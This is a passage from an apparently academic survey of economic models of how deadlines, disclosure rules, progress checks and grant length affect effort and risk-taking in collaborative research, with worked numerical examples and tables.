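Hiding successes wastes some time because, once both partners have succeeded, each still waits for the other, not knowing that the other has succeeded too. This unnecessary wait averages 0.72 years, counting cases where it doesn't occur as zero. But delay does little harm in the example, so the wait lowers each partner's payoff by only 0.02.

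Whoever sets the deadline here can misjudge the best date by a fairly wide margin and still help the partners, because any deadline between about eight months and eight and a half years is better for them than none. As in Bonatti and Hörner's model, a deadline that is too late is safer than one that is too early, though the difference is small for errors of a few months. A deadline a year too early lowers each partner's payoff by 0.11, compared with 0.03 for one a year too late.

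### Parkinson's Law, and deadlines that slow a project down

In 1955 C. N. Parkinson proposed, half-jokingly, that work expands to fill the time available for it. Campbell and colleagues derive a very similar result for partners who plan sensibly and want the same thing. With any deadline up to Y, the partners carry out the project only on the last day. If the deadline is between X and Y, they also do no more work in the extra time, so the same amount of work is spread more thinly rather than expanding.

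A deadline can make the project take longer than it would without one. In the example, the project takes 6.67 years on average without a deadline, because partners tell each other about a success as soon as they have one. Any deadline later than 6.67 years makes that average longer. With a deadline of 8.57 years, the project always takes 8.57 years. With a deadline of 12 years, the partners have a 60 per cent chance of reaching the silent phase, in which case they wait until the end, and the project takes 7.8 years on average.

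A late deadline slows the project, compared with having none, only if the second success is fairly valuable. Campbell and colleagues show that v₂/v₁ must exceed φ̄/(1 − φ̄), which is one-sixth in the example. If v₂ were 0.1 instead of 0.3, a successful partner would keep quiet for at most 2.2 years, and any deadline would speed up the project.

The slower project is also better. At a deadline of Y, it is worth 1.20 to each partner instead of 1.00, so their payoff is no lower than without a deadline. A generous deadline may therefore improve the work but cause more delay, which makes it more suitable for a funder who wants a good result than for one who wants a quick result or only a backstop against endless delay.

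### What moves the best date

The formula for the best deadline is

X = (1/λm) × ln[(v₁ − v₂)/(c/λ − v₂)].

Partners with more capacity need an earlier deadline. If each could do twice as much work in a year, X would fall from 1.95 years to 0.97, since they would reach the same chance of success in half the time. Higher costs also require an earlier deadline, because partners give up sooner when success is expensive. Raising c from 0.4 to 0.5 reduces X to 1.25 years.

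More valuable successes justify a later deadline. X rises to 2.20 years if the first success is worth 1.2, and falls to 1.39 if the second is worth only 0.2. An increase in λ, the rate of success per unit of effort, can make the best deadline later or earlier, because it makes effort more worthwhile but also makes the other partner likely to succeed sooner. The delay cost has no effect on the best deadline as long as it is low enough for successful partners to keep quiet until the end.

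A larger team needs an earlier deadline too, because each member knows that more people may already have succeeded. With a third partner in the example, X falls to 0.69 years. The extra person speeds up the project but leaves each partner's payoff at about 0.80. Y falls to 7.5 years if a third success is worth nothing, but rises to 12.4 years if a third is worth as much as the second, because a successful partner then has two people to wait for.

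### Whether to make partners disclose

In this model, requiring partners to report progress promptly removes most of the benefit of a deadline. Campbell and colleagues prove that, if the deadline is set well in each case, partners are better off when they can hide their successes than when they must disclose them. In the example, a disclosure rule lowers the best available payoff from 0.80 to 0.60.

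Short deadlines are the exception. If the deadline is no later than Δ, partners work full time whether or not successes are public, so hiding does not increase their effort. It still causes delay, which makes it harmful if the pair has no use for a second success. Suppose v₂ is 0.2, so that a second success is worth 0.4 to the two partners together, the same as it costs to produce before counting the delay. With a deadline of six months, each partner gets 0.496 if successes are public and 0.491 if they are private. The difference is small, and the partners could do much better by extending the deadline to 1.39 years and hiding their successes, which would give each of them 0.71.

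In that last case the partners work too much. Under the joint optimum they would stop after the first success, having done one person-year of work on average, but with the best deadline they do one and a half. Free-riding normally leads to too little work, but hiding successes can more than offset this.

Campbell and colleagues point out in the 2011 version that poor communication can end the silence, as a disclosure rule does. If the member who makes the decision cannot ask what the others know, everyone with evidence passes it on immediately so that it doesn't go unused. The incentive to search then falls to its level when successes are public.

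Bonuses have mixed effects for a similar reason. A bonus for every partner who has a success when the project is carried out makes partners work longer, but it also gives successful partners more to wait for. In the example, a bonus of 0.02 would lengthen X to 2.17 years and Y to 8.86 years.

Campbell and colleagues suggest two arrangements that avoid this trade-off. One is a payment to each partner that shrinks the longer the project takes. If it shrinks at a rate of cm − δ, or 0.37 a year in the example, both partners lose enough by delaying that they work full time and disclose successes at once. They then finish in six months on average. Not counting the payments, which someone has to fund, each partner gets 0.785, almost as much as with the best deadline, in about a quarter of the time.

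The other arrangement is a moderator who does none of the research and decides when to carry out the project. Partners can report successes to the moderator in confidence, which avoids discouraging each other, and the moderator ends the project once both have succeeded. Adding a moderator to the best deadline raises each partner's payoff to 0.82. If only the moderator can end the project, the payoff is higher still without a deadline, 0.855, because the partners keep working until both have succeeded.

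A moderator who cares about the quality and date of the result but not about the partners' effort is more useful to them than one who wants to spare them unnecessary work. The more considerate moderator would end the project after the first success whenever a second was not worth the pair's effort, and partners who expected this would hide their successes.

### How much depends on the second success

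The benefit of hiding comes from the chance of a second success, so it shrinks when a second success is worth less. The best deadline adds 0.20 to each partner's payoff when v₂ is 0.3, 0.11 when v₂ is 0.2, and 0.03 when v₂ is 0.1. If a second success is worth nothing, a successful partner has no reason to wait, and the model reduces to the case of public successes, in which a deadline doesn't help.

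Two laboratories trying to prove the same theorem are close to that extreme, since a second proof usually adds little. Campbell and colleagues' argument suits projects in which several findings are worth more than one, such as a search for independent evidence or for a range of possible treatments, so it doesn't strengthen the case for deadlines in the kind of search Bonatti and Hörner describe.

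Nor does it apply when one partner's success makes the other's more valuable. If each partner has to supply one half of a machine, news that the first half works encourages the person building the second. Two studies support this distinction, although they deal with visible effort rather than hidden successes. Winter (2010), in *Transparency and incentives among peers*, finds that an employer can motivate a team more cheaply when its members see more of each other's work, if their efforts are complements. Bag and Pepito (2012) study a joint project in which two people choose their efforts in two rounds. They find that seeing each other's effort never reduces the work done and sometimes increases it when the efforts are complements, but makes no difference when they are substitutes.

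*Incentives for Collective Innovation* (Curello, 2021) also supports the idea that a right to hide successes can help a group. Curello studies people who share a technology and divide their time between using it and improving it. A small improvement makes the technology more rewarding to use, so everyone spends less time on further improvements, which can leave the group worse off than if nobody had made the improvement. Curello shows that people work harder and have higher payoffs in the symmetric equilibrium if they may discard an innovation after seeing its size. The same holds if they may hide it, as long as they cannot secretly develop it further.

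Curello's result does not need a deadline, whereas in Campbell and colleagues' model, partners gain from hiding a success only if there is a deadline. The two models also differ in what people hide. In Curello's model, minor improvements cause the harm, and the group loses whatever it discards. Campbell and colleagues' partners hide the success that matters most but eventually use it.

### Doubt about the project, and a simpler way to divide the work

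Campbell and colleagues assume that the partners know the project is feasible. If they don't, a partner who works without success has two reasons to be discouraged. The project may be impossible, and if it isn't, the other partner has probably succeeded already. On the last day, the expected value of a success, multiplied by the belief p that the project is feasible, must still cover the cost of effort.

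This shortens the full-effort deadline from 1.95 years to 1.10 if the partners in the example start with a belief of 0.9. If they start at 0.5, the deadline falls to 0.19 years, or about ten weeks, and neither partner is likely to find anything in that time. So hiding successes helps partners most when they are already fairly sure that the project can succeed, and the mechanism is weak in the uncertain projects for which Bonatti and Hörner recommend a deadline.

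The benefit of the deadline also depends on what the partners would do without one. The payoff of 0.60 is for partners who behave alike. Campbell and colleagues note another equilibrium without a deadline, in which one partner works full time and the other does nothing. In the example, the one who works gets 0.57 and the idle one gets 0.97, an average of 0.77. That is close to the 0.80 they get with the best deadline, and the project takes one year instead of nearly two. Partners who can agree on who does the work, perhaps because they will swap roles on the next project, need a deadline much less. For partners who can't agree, or who would each insist on being the idle one, the right comparison is with 0.60.

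### Who pays for the silence

The delay cost δ covers only what the partners lose by waiting, but people outside the partnership may lose much more. In the example with the best deadline, the first success usually comes within the first six months and then goes unused for about a year and a half. If the success is a way to correct a dangerous fault in a drug or an AI system, for example, other people remain exposed while the partner who could correct it waits for a second idea.

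Outsiders would still usually prefer this to no deadline, because without one the partners would take 6.67 years on average to find even one solution. But they might prefer a disclosure rule with a deadline of 0.72 years. That combination gives them a 76 per cent chance of a success they can use immediately, instead of a 98 per cent chance of one they have to wait nearly two years for. An outsider who needs only one success would choose the disclosure rule if they discount the future at more than about 15 per cent a year. The partners would object, because the rule would reduce each partner's payoff by a quarter.

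## The view that checks on progress and the type of project matter more than the date

In the models so far, a breakthrough can come on any day and nobody knows how near it is. But much joint research progresses gradually. Partners who are assembling a dataset or testing a list of compounds can see how much they have done and often know how much is left. For projects like these, some economists think the date of the deadline matters less than when partners check their progress and what past work implies about the work that remains.

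### Why partners who see their progress start too fast

Georgiadis studies n partners who must complete a known amount of work, Q. Their efforts add up, with no randomness in progress. Working at effort a reduces a partner's payoff by a²/2 per unit of time, so doubling effort quadruples the reduction. If the total reaches Q by the deadline, each partner receives a prize V. Everyone can see the total at every moment.

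Since the burden of effort rises faster than effort itself, the partners should spread the work out. They should also do slightly more of it later, because they discount the future at rate r. Under the joint optimum, each partner's effort therefore grows at rate r. In equilibrium with n partners, it grows at only rn/(2n − 1), or two-thirds of r for two partners. The partners do too much of the work early, which Georgiadis calls frontloading.

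Georgiadis (2014), in *Projects and Team Dynamics*, shows in a related model with random progress and no deadline that people work harder the closer a project is to completion, because the prize is nearer. A partner who moves the project forward today can expect the others to do more tomorrow, so partners work to spur each other on. In Bonatti and Hörner's model, hard work without success has the opposite effect, because it makes the others lose hope.

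As an example, take two partners with Q = 2, V = 1 and r = 0.1, and measure time in years. One unit of effort kept up for a year produces one unit of work. Georgiadis's formulas then give these results:

| Deadline | Effort of each partner, first day | Effort of each partner, last day | Payoff of each partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 years | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.552 |
| 2.53 years | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.603 |
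| 3.5 years | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.585 |
| None (they finish after 4.48 years) | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.550 |
| Joint optimum (they finish after 2.53 years) | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.603 |

Without a deadline, the partners free-ride and take almost two years too long. A deadline at the date when they ought to finish raises each partner's payoff by about a tenth. Georgiadis reports that the best deadline is close to this date for a wide range of parameter values. Any deadline from about 1.5 to 4.5 years is better than none, but the partners would abandon the project if they had less than about six months.

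The gain is much larger than the gain of about 1 per cent in the running example for Bonatti and Hörner's model, where a deadline brings early successes forward but rules out late ones. Here the partners know how much work they need to do, so an earlier date makes them finish sooner without reducing their chance of finishing.

Georgiadis stresses that no deadline can remove frontloading. A shorter deadline makes the partners work harder on every day of the project, but their effort still grows too slowly. In the example, with a deadline of 2.53 years, they start about 4 per cent above the ideal effort and end about 4 per cent below it. This inefficiency lowers each partner's payoff by only about 0.0001. Even with ten partners and a project that ought to take seven years, frontloading would add less than 1 per cent to the cost of the work. Partners therefore have little reason to worry about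 frontloading if the deadline is sure to hold.

### A check that can take the place of a deadline

Frontloading disappears if the partners agree not to look at their progress until the deadline. Nobody can then encourage the others by working early, so each partner spreads their share of the work over time in the way that burdens them least. With a deadline of 2.53 years, the result is exactly the joint optimum.

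Hiding progress is more useful when partners doubt that the deadline will hold. If they reach it with the work unfinished, they will all want to extend it, and knowing this, they have less reason to finish on time. Georgiadis proposes scheduling one check on the date the project should be finished, and the next one a long time later. The partners cannot collect the prize until a check confirms that the work is complete, so if they miss the first date by even a little, they have to wait for the second.

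The gap between the first and second looks has to be long because the partners split the remaining work equally, so a partner who holds back before the first look makes up only part of the difference. With two partners, someone who skips ten hours of work has to do only five of them later. In the example, if the second look came one year after the first, a partner could raise their own payoff from 0.60 to 0.64 by holding back. With a gap of about two years or more, holding back no longer raises their payoff. The first look then works as a deadline without anyone having to threaten to cancel the project.

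But the partners still have to keep a promise not to look again too soon. Suppose one of them has held back and they find 40 per cent of the work unfinished at the first look. Both would now gain by bringing the next look forward from two years away to about eleven months. If they expect to do so, holding back becomes attractive again. Georgiadis assumes that they can commit themselves to the schedule of looks but not to the deadline. That may be reasonable if an outside body carries out the inspections and books them years ahead, but it is less plausible if the partners can check progress at any time by opening a shared folder.

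Külpmann considers a version in which partners cannot see each other's progress but receive the prize as soon as the work is complete. In one equilibrium, they finish on the ideal date without a deadline. Each plans to stop on that date whether or not the project is complete, so a partner who holds back has to make up all the missing work alone. This equilibrium too seems fragile, since partners who saw that the prize had not arrived would have good reason to carry on.

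The timing of a progress check also matters when the final deadline is firm. A review halfway through the 2.53 years would make both partners hold back at first, because they would share the work of making up any shortfall afterwards. They would do only 31 per cent of the work before the review, then double their effort immediately after it. Each partner's payoff would fall to 0.584, below the 0.603 they get if they see their progress either all the time or not at all.

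If there is a deadline, partners who see everything have another way to reach the joint optimum. They can agree to work at the ideal pace and to go back to free-riding as soon as their total progress falls behind. Georgiadis proves that this is an equilibrium but treats it as a special case. It works only if the partners detect a shortfall immediately and only slacking can cause one.

That second condition points to the main limit of his results. Progress in the model is certain and everyone knows everyone else's costs, so the partners can work out where the project stands without checking. As Georgiadis points out, real partners might learn something useful from a check, such as that an approach has stalled, and would have to weigh that benefit against the check's effect on incentives. In *Breakthroughs, Deadlines, and Self-Reported Progress*, Green and Taylor (2016) study one person under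 contract on a project with several stages, and find that the employer does strictly worse if that person is less able to observe their own progress.

When progress depends partly on luck, a fixed date may not be the right rule for stopping. Bonatti, Cetemen and Toikka (2026), in *Optimal Project Management*, study an employer who can see a project's progress but not the effort of the one person working on it. Setbacks can undo earlier progress. The best contract ends the project when it has fallen too far behind its target, however long that takes, whereas a deadline would treat a nearly finished project the same as one that has made no progress. Because effort is hidden, the employer gives up after a smaller setback than would be best for the two of them together.

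### When nobody knows how much work is needed

In Külpmann's model, the partners don't know how much work the project needs, but they agree on how likely each possible amount is. They cannot see each other's work and learn only whether the project has succeeded yet.

What matters in this model is the hazard rate, which measures how likely the next small piece of work is to finish the project, given that all the work so far has not. If F(y) is the probability that an amount of work y is enough, and f(y) is the corresponding density, the hazard rate is

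h(y) = f(y)/(1 − F(y)).

The hazard rate is constant for someone rolling a die until it shows a six, because every roll has a one-in-six chance however many have failed. It rises for someone searching a hundred boxes for a document that is certainly in one of them. The first box has a 1 per cent chance of containing it, but after fifty empty boxes the next has a 2 per cent chance, and if the first ninety-nine are empty, the last is certain to contain it. In a project that may be impossible, like Bonatti and Hörner's, the hazard rate falls as failures accumulate.

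If the hazard rate rises, partners encourage each other by working early, which offsets some of the free-riding. If it falls, early work that fails discourages the others, giving each partner a further reason to hold back. Effort can decline over time only if the hazard rate falls at some point and the partners are impatient. Partners searching boxes would therefore speed up.

Külpmann therefore recommends large teams for projects with a rising hazard rate, where encouragement can even make each member work harder than in a small team, and small teams for projects that may turn out to be impossible. He also suggests defining success as trying every reasonable solution rather than solving the problem, which may be impossible. The team then knows that it will finish, and each failure brings it closer. This should help if the partners or their funder value knowing that nothing works. If they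 value only a solution, the new definition gives them a reason to try every option without making it worthwhile to do so.

### The rush before the deadline

In Külpmann's model, partners work harder as the deadline approaches, whatever the hazard rate. He calls this the last-minute rush and traces it to the cost of effort, which he sets at ca². Because this cost rises faster than effort, partners with plenty of time prefer to work slowly, hoping to succeed before they have had to do much. As time runs out, they can no longer spread the work over as many days, and they accept a higher cost per hour rather than lose their chance of success.

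The rush before a deadline is easiest to see when the hazard rate is constant. Suppose there are two partners, success comes at a rate of 1 per unit of effort, the prize is 1, the cost parameter c is 1 and the discount rate is 0.1. Without a deadline, each partner would exert a steady effort of 0.15. With a distant deadline, each exerts 0.16 with five years left, 0.22 with two years left, 0.29 with one year left and 0.50 on the last day.

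Someone working alone on this project would also increase their effort as the deadline approached, from 0.23 when it is far away to the same 0.50 on the last day. If two partners chose the effort that was best for them jointly, it would rise more steeply, from 0.27 to 1. A burst of activity before a deadline is therefore poor evidence that people were slacking earlier, and Külpmann warns managers against punishing it.

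He also writes that Bonatti and Hörner's model has no such rush, because cost there is proportional to effort. The partners in that model do switch to full-time work as a late deadline approaches, though only because they have stopped waiting for each other. In Külpmann's model, the rush occurs even when there is nobody to wait for.

Rising costs also make deadlines less useful. In the constant-hazard example, each partner's payoff is 0.70 without a deadline, 0.67 with a deadline of five years, 0.56 with two years and 0.41 with one. The reason is general for this kind of project. A partner's effort at any moment is

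a = λ(1 − w)/(2c),

where λ is the hazard rate and w is what the partner expects from the rest of the project if no success comes now. A deadline can raise effort only by lowering w. On the first day, w is the partner's entire expected payoff, so a deadline that makes the partners start faster must also leave them worse off.

This argument doesn't cover projects whose hazard rate changes. For those, Külpmann (2015), in *Procrastination and Projects*, an earlier version of the work, reports simulations in which the latest possible deadline was always the best. He left open whether an exception exists, and the 2025 version does not repeat the claim. The result would differ strikingly from Bonatti and Hörner's, since the project may be impossible in both models and only the shape of the cost differs. In Bonatti and Hörner's model, cost is proportional to effort, so doing the same work faster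 doesn't raise its total cost, whereas in Külpmann's model it does. The gain from a deadline in Bonatti and Hörner's model was so small that even a modest extra cost could eliminate it.

Georgiadis also assumes that costs rise faster than effort, but a deadline helps the partners in his model considerably. They know exactly how much work will earn the prize, so they can respond to an earlier deadline by finishing sooner. In Külpmann's model, partners can only accept a lower chance of success or bear higher effort costs to maintain it.

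### When someone else pays for the work

In the models discussed so far, the partners choose their own deadline and share the benefit. Moroni (2022), in *Experimentation in organizations*, studies an employer who pays a team to complete a project with two milestones. Either milestone may be impossible, and the team can start on the second only after someone reaches the first. The employer can see who makes each breakthrough but not how much effort anyone puts in, and can pay bonuses but not impose fines.

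With a single milestone, the employer pays only the person who reaches it. A worker loses the bonus if someone else succeeds first, so competition discourages delay, whereas Bonatti and Hörner's partners gain from each other's success. But the employer still has to pay more than the work costs to keep workers from secretly slacking. A worker who does so stays more hopeful than the employer supposes, and would later gladly work for a bonus meant to persuade someone more discouraged. Moroni calls the excess pay a procrastination rent.

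These rents lead the employer to end the project too soon, at n/(n + 1) of the efficient time with n workers. Suppose an employer hires the two researchers in the running example for Bonatti and Hörner's model and values the breakthrough at 2, the sum of their two prizes. The efficient plan is for both to work full time for 1.10 years, but the employer stops them after 0.73. The bonus for a breakthrough rises from 0.61 on the first day to 1.07 on the last, although 0.40 would be enough to cover the expected cost of working on the first day.

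If the employer let the workers continue for the full 1.10 years, the last day's bonus would have to be 2, leaving no profit on that day's work. Ending a little earlier therefore costs the employer almost nothing, and it lowers the bonus on every earlier day because workers have less opportunity to delay. A deadline in this model is partly a way of saving on wages, so a funder may set a short one even when the research is still worthwhile.

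The second milestone brings free-riding back, because everyone can profit from the second stage and so each worker gains when a colleague completes the first. The employer therefore gives more time in the second stage to the person who made the first breakthrough and less to the others. Extra time is a better reward than a bonus of the same value, because it also produces more research. The employer may even give identical workers different amounts of time in the first stage, so that they can rely less on each other's work. Wolf (2018), in *Informative Milestones in Experimentation*, finds a related pattern for one worker when the time taken to reach the first milestone indicates the whole project's quality. The employer sets a later deadline for the second stage after an early success, and may replace the worker after a late one.

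A deadline may also have no effect on someone whose pay doesn't depend on what the project has achieved by then. Rahmani, Roels and Karmarkar (2017), in *Collaborative Work Dynamics in Projects with Co-Production*, study a client and a vendor who develop something together, such as software. In every period each chooses high or low effort, and the probability that the project moves forward one step depends on both choices. Each step adds value for the client, but less than the step before. The client can stop whenever the result is good enough.

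If the client can verify the vendor's effort, both should work hard in two situations. The first is when the deadline is near and they have achieved little, which Rahmani and colleagues call the deadline effect. The second, the milestone effect, is when they are close to the point at which the client will stop, because a final push brings the reward sooner.

If the client can't verify effort and pays a fee per period plus a fixed bonus at the end, only the milestone effect remains. A vendor close to the target works hard to collect the bonus early. A vendor still far from the target as the deadline approaches does the minimum, because it will soon receive the same bonus anyway, and the client works hard alone. Projects that start well therefore tend to finish early, and those that stall tend to remain stalled until the deadline.

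This finding follows quite directly from the assumption that the vendor receives the same bonus for a poor result as for a good one. Such contracts are common, though, and perform better than one might expect. In 250 simulated projects with the best available fee and bonus, the median loss relative to verifiable effort was about 5 per cent, although the worst was 45 per cent. The average loss was 8 per cent with only a bonus and 27 per cent with only a fee. Partners who share a project's benefit are more like the client, since they lose something if it ends at a low level, while a member paid mainly for taking part would be more like the vendor.

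### What the models assume

The models reach different conclusions about deadlines largely because they describe different projects. A deadline helps most when the partners lose little from an earlier date, either because they know how much work is needed or, as in Campbell and colleagues' model, because each keeps working without knowing that the other has succeeded. It helps least when success depends on luck and hurrying is burdensome. Except where Georgiadis considers renegotiation, the comparison below assumes that a deadline will hold once set.

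| Model | What people know about the work needed | What they see | Cost of effort | What a deadline does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonatti and Hörner | The project may be impossible | Successes, but not effort | Proportional to effort | Speeds up work but ends the search too soon, for a small net gain |
| Campbell and colleagues | Success is possible, and a second success adds value | Only the successes that others disclose | Proportional to effort | Helps a good deal if partners can hide successes, and not at all if they can't |
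| Georgiadis (2017) | The exact amount | Total progress, either always or on set dates | Rises faster than effort | Helps a good deal if it holds; a well-timed check can replace it |
| Külpmann | Only the probability of each possible amount | Whether the project has succeeded | Rises faster than effort | Causes a late rush, and never raised payoffs in the 2015 simulations |
| Moroni | Either of two milestones may be impossible | Who reaches each milestone | Proportional to effort | Saves the employer money by ending work too soon |
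| Rahmani and colleagues | Each step takes an uncertain time, and every step adds value | Total progress | Either high or low | Motivates the client, but not a vendor on a fixed bonus |
| Bonatti and colleagues | The expected amount, which changes with luck | Total progress | Rises faster than effort | Plays no part, because the employer stops when progress falls too low |

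## The view that deadlines push researchers towards safe and shallow work

In nearly all the models so far, the partners have already chosen their project and decide only how hard to work on it. Real researchers also choose what to work on, and a deadline affects that choice. Work that cannot produce results before the deadline brings them no reward, however good it is, so critics of deadlines expect researchers to pick questions they can answer in time.

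The running example can be extended to show how strong this effect can be. Suppose the two partners can choose between a quick approach, which needs one breakthrough, and an ambitious one, which needs two in a row. Both approaches are certain to work eventually, and each breakthrough arrives at a rate of 1 per person-year. If both partners work full time until the seven-month deadline that was best for them in Bonatti and Hörner's model, the quick approach succeeds with a probability of 68 per cent and the ambitious one with a probability of 32 per cent. Leaving aside effort costs and impatience, the ambitious approach is better only if its result is worth more than twice as much. With a two-year deadline, the probabilities are 98 and 91 per cent, and the ambitious result has to be worth only 8 per cent more.

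But partners who have two years may not work full time, because they can again wait for each other to do the work. A deadline close enough to prevent this may leave too little time for the ambitious approach.

### Why exploration needs time to fail

Trying a new method usually lowers a researcher's output at first. *Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) studies when that loss is worth accepting and how an employer can persuade a researcher to accept it.

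In Manso's model, a researcher works for two periods and succeeds or fails in each. With the numbers he uses for his figures, the conventional method succeeds half the time. The new method has a 30 per cent chance of success in the first period. In the second period, its chance rises to 70 per cent if it succeeded in the first and falls to 13 per cent if it failed. These numbers would fit a method that probably doesn't work at all but, if it does work, succeeds 70 per cent of the time.

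With only one period left, the researcher should use the conventional method, because 0.5 is more than 0.3. With two periods, the researcher can try the new method, keep it after a success and go back to the conventional one after a failure. The expected number of successes in the second period is then

0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.56,

compared with 0.5 for someone who never tried anything new. The experiment costs 0.2 successes in the first period and gains 0.06 in the second, so it isn't worthwhile here. Every further period adds another 0.06, however, and with five periods the gain of 0.24 finally exceeds the cost. A researcher who expects the project to end after four periods or fewer will stay with the conventional method, even though the new one might be much better.

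An employer may want the new method tried anyway, perhaps because others will benefit from what the researcher learns. The employer sees successes and failures but not what the researcher did to produce them. The researcher can also idle, which still brings success a quarter of the time. If either method costs the researcher 1 per period and pay cannot be negative, Manso's formulas give the cheapest contracts:

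| Results in the two periods | Total pay, to encourage the conventional method | Total pay, to encourage the new method |
|---|---|---|
| Success, then success | 8.00 | 13.33 |
| Failure, then success | 4.00 | 4.67 |
| Failure, then failure | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| Success, then failure | 4.00 | 0.00 |

To encourage the conventional method, the employer pays 4 for each success. Under the contract for the new method, someone who fails twice earns more than someone who succeeds and then fails. This is because an early success is more likely with the conventional method, so rewarding it would encourage the researcher to play safe. The large reward is for two successes in a row, which are much more likely when someone has found a new method that works than when someone is idling. The small payment for early failure makes the researcher less afraid to try the new method. On its own it would also reward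 idling, so the employer has to combine it with the large reward for two successes.

Short contracts cannot provide these incentives. A researcher who idles four-fifths of the time and otherwise uses the conventional method has the same 30 per cent chance of an early success as one who explores, with a fifth of the effort. An employer who can pay only for the current period's results therefore cannot reward exploration without making an easier option more attractive. In this example, short contracts work only if the new method takes less than about 28 per cent of the effort that the conventional one does.

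The threat of dismissal after an early failure discourages idling, but it also makes the conventional method more attractive because that method fails less often. Manso finds that when exploration takes a lot of effort from the researcher, the employer should promise to keep the researcher on even in some cases where it will later want to dismiss them.

A common end date differs somewhat from dismissal for failure because it applies to everyone. Manso's argument is strongest against dates that arrive before a failed attempt can lead to something better. Economists also disagree about whether rewards for exploration should always come late. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, discussed earlier, recommends early rewards to steer a researcher's exploration, so the right timing seems to depend on what an early success reveals about the approach that produced it.

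### When people act before they have thought

In Manso's model, a researcher chooses between an old method and a new one. In Carnehl and Schneider's *On Risk and Time Pressure* (2021), someone already has a promising idea and can either pursue it ("doing") or look for a better one ("thinking").

Doing, or working on the current idea, may solve the problem at any moment. But the idea may be fundamentally flawed, and the researcher loses confidence in it the longer the work fails. Thinking eventually produces a sounder approach, which the researcher then needs time to turn into a solution. Thinking therefore becomes less valuable as the deadline nears, and a new approach found on the last day is worthless because no time remains to develop it.

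Take a researcher who gives the first idea a 60 per cent chance of being sound. A sound idea produces a solution at a rate of 1 per year of doing. A year of thinking produces a better approach at the same rate, and turning that approach into a solution takes another year on average. The solution is worth B = 5 and work costs c = 0.5 a year. With τ years left, a better approach is worth

V(τ) = (B − c)(1 − e^(−τ)).

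The researcher stops thinking and goes back to the first idea for good once the probability that it is sound exceeds

(V(τ) + cτ)/(B + cτ).

In the example this happens with 0.98 years left. Carnehl and Schneider call the final phase a Hail Mary, after the desperate long pass at the end of an American football game. If the researcher starts with less than 0.98 years until the deadline, they never think.

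A very distant deadline can also delay thinking. The researcher tries the first idea before looking for another, because it might work and save that effort. If it doesn't, the researcher expects to have plenty of time left. Carnehl and Schneider call this a false start, a term they take from work on failed start-ups. In the example, it occurs when the deadline is more than about four years away.

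| Deadline | What the researcher does until something works | Solved with the first idea | Solved with a better approach | Total chance of a solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | Pursues the first idea throughout | 24% | 0% | 24% |
| 2 years | Thinks for a year, then returns to the first idea | 13% | 50% | 64% |
| 3 years | Thinks for two years, then returns to the first idea | 5% | 77% | 82% |
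| 5 years | Tries the first idea for 8 weeks, thinks for four years, then returns to it | 9% | 87% | 96% |

Under the six-month deadline, the researcher is right to act at once, because thinking for the whole six months would give only a 9 per cent chance of a solution. The deadline rules out the careful approach, and urging the researcher to be more thorough would not change that.

Carnehl and Schneider also suggest that investors could use a moderately short deadline to prevent false starts. They prove that a researcher who begins with the first idea is less likely to solve the problem than one who leaves all such attempts until the end. But with five years in the example, the false start lowers the chance of a solution by only about 0.2 percentage points. A three-year deadline would prevent the false start but lower the chance by 14 points. This use of deadlines therefore makes most sense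 for a funder who values the thinking itself, perhaps because the findings also help other projects.

Carnehl and Schneider assume that the researcher always works full time, so their model leaves out the main benefit of a deadline, which is to speed up people who are waiting. Bonatti and Hörner instead leave out the choice of approach. A group with both problems would have to weigh the two effects, and neither model shows how large they would be together.

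### Scientists with longer horizons

The best-known evidence for Manso's argument comes from two American funders of biomedical research. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private organisation, places few conditions on what the scientists it supports study, and it tolerates early failure. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal funder, mostly pays for specified projects and judges the results when scientists apply for renewal.

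Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011), in *Incentives and Creativity*, compared 73 Hughes institute appointees with NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes. The institute chooses people who are already doing well, so a simple comparison would exaggerate its effect. To reduce this bias, they gave more weight to the NIH-funded scientists whose earlier careers most resembled those of the Hughes scientists. They then compared how much each group's output changed after the time of appointment.

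The Hughes scientists published 39 per cent more papers than the comparison implied they otherwise would have, and 96 per cent more papers in the top 1 per cent by citations. They moved into new subjects more often. They also had more failures, publishing about 35 per cent more papers that drew fewer citations than their least-cited work from before their appointment.

These results fit the idea that scientists take more risks when failure would harm them less. But weak papers increased roughly in line with papers overall, so the increase in failures is weaker evidence than it first appears. The share of outstanding papers changed most, which could also reflect better resources or skill at picking scientists who were about to do their best work. Weighting may not remove that selection effect, because it adjusts only for differences that appear in the records.

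The comparison also does little to isolate the effect of grant length. Hughes appointments lasted five years at the time and federal grants could last up to five, so the two differed less in length than in money, freedom and the treatment of failure. Myers and Tham (2023) similarly object in *Money, Time, and Grant Design* that it is hard to attribute the results to any one feature of the Hughes grants or to know how far they apply to other scientists.

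Myers and Tham tried to isolate the effect of grant length by asking 4,175 American professors what they would do with a hypothetical grant. They randomly varied its size from $100,000 to $2 million and its length from two to ten years. Each professor chose the two most important changes from a list of five that the grant could allow, including riskier projects, faster work, new directions and greater accuracy.

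In the survey, professors gave less priority to speed when grants were longer. Tenured professors were also more likely to choose riskier projects, but untenured ones were not. This makes sense if untenured professors care more about the date of their tenure decision, which a longer grant doesn't move. Longer grants did not make either group more likely to choose greater accuracy, so the survey doesn't support the view that more time leads to more careful work.

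Making a grant 15 to 30 per cent longer or larger, about as much as a funder might realistically do, changed the probability of choosing any given strategy by only 1 or 2 percentage points. Professors were willing to give up only about $50,000 of funding for an extra year. Only about 3 per cent of the people invited completed the survey, although they resembled the others in funding and publications. What professors say about an imaginary grant may also differ from what they would do with a real one. Evidence from real grants longer than six years is scarce because funders rarely award them.

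*The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) summarises a study by Veugelers and colleagues (2022) of European Research Council grants. Early-career scientists who won a grant were more likely to do risky research than unsuccessful applicants, but advanced scientists were not. The American survey pointed to a different group, but the findings don't directly contradict each other, since Veugelers and colleagues compared having a grant with not having one, while Myers and Tham compared longer grants with shorter ones. Young scientists may need funding before the length of a grant affects how much risk they take.

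### What happens when the grant runs out

A deadline can discourage risky work even if it leaves enough time to finish, because someone will judge the results when the deadline arrives. *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* (Azoulay and Greenblatt, 2025) studies this using 103,164 funding periods of the NIH's standard research grant between 1980 and 2015. At the end of each period, the scientist could compete for renewal.

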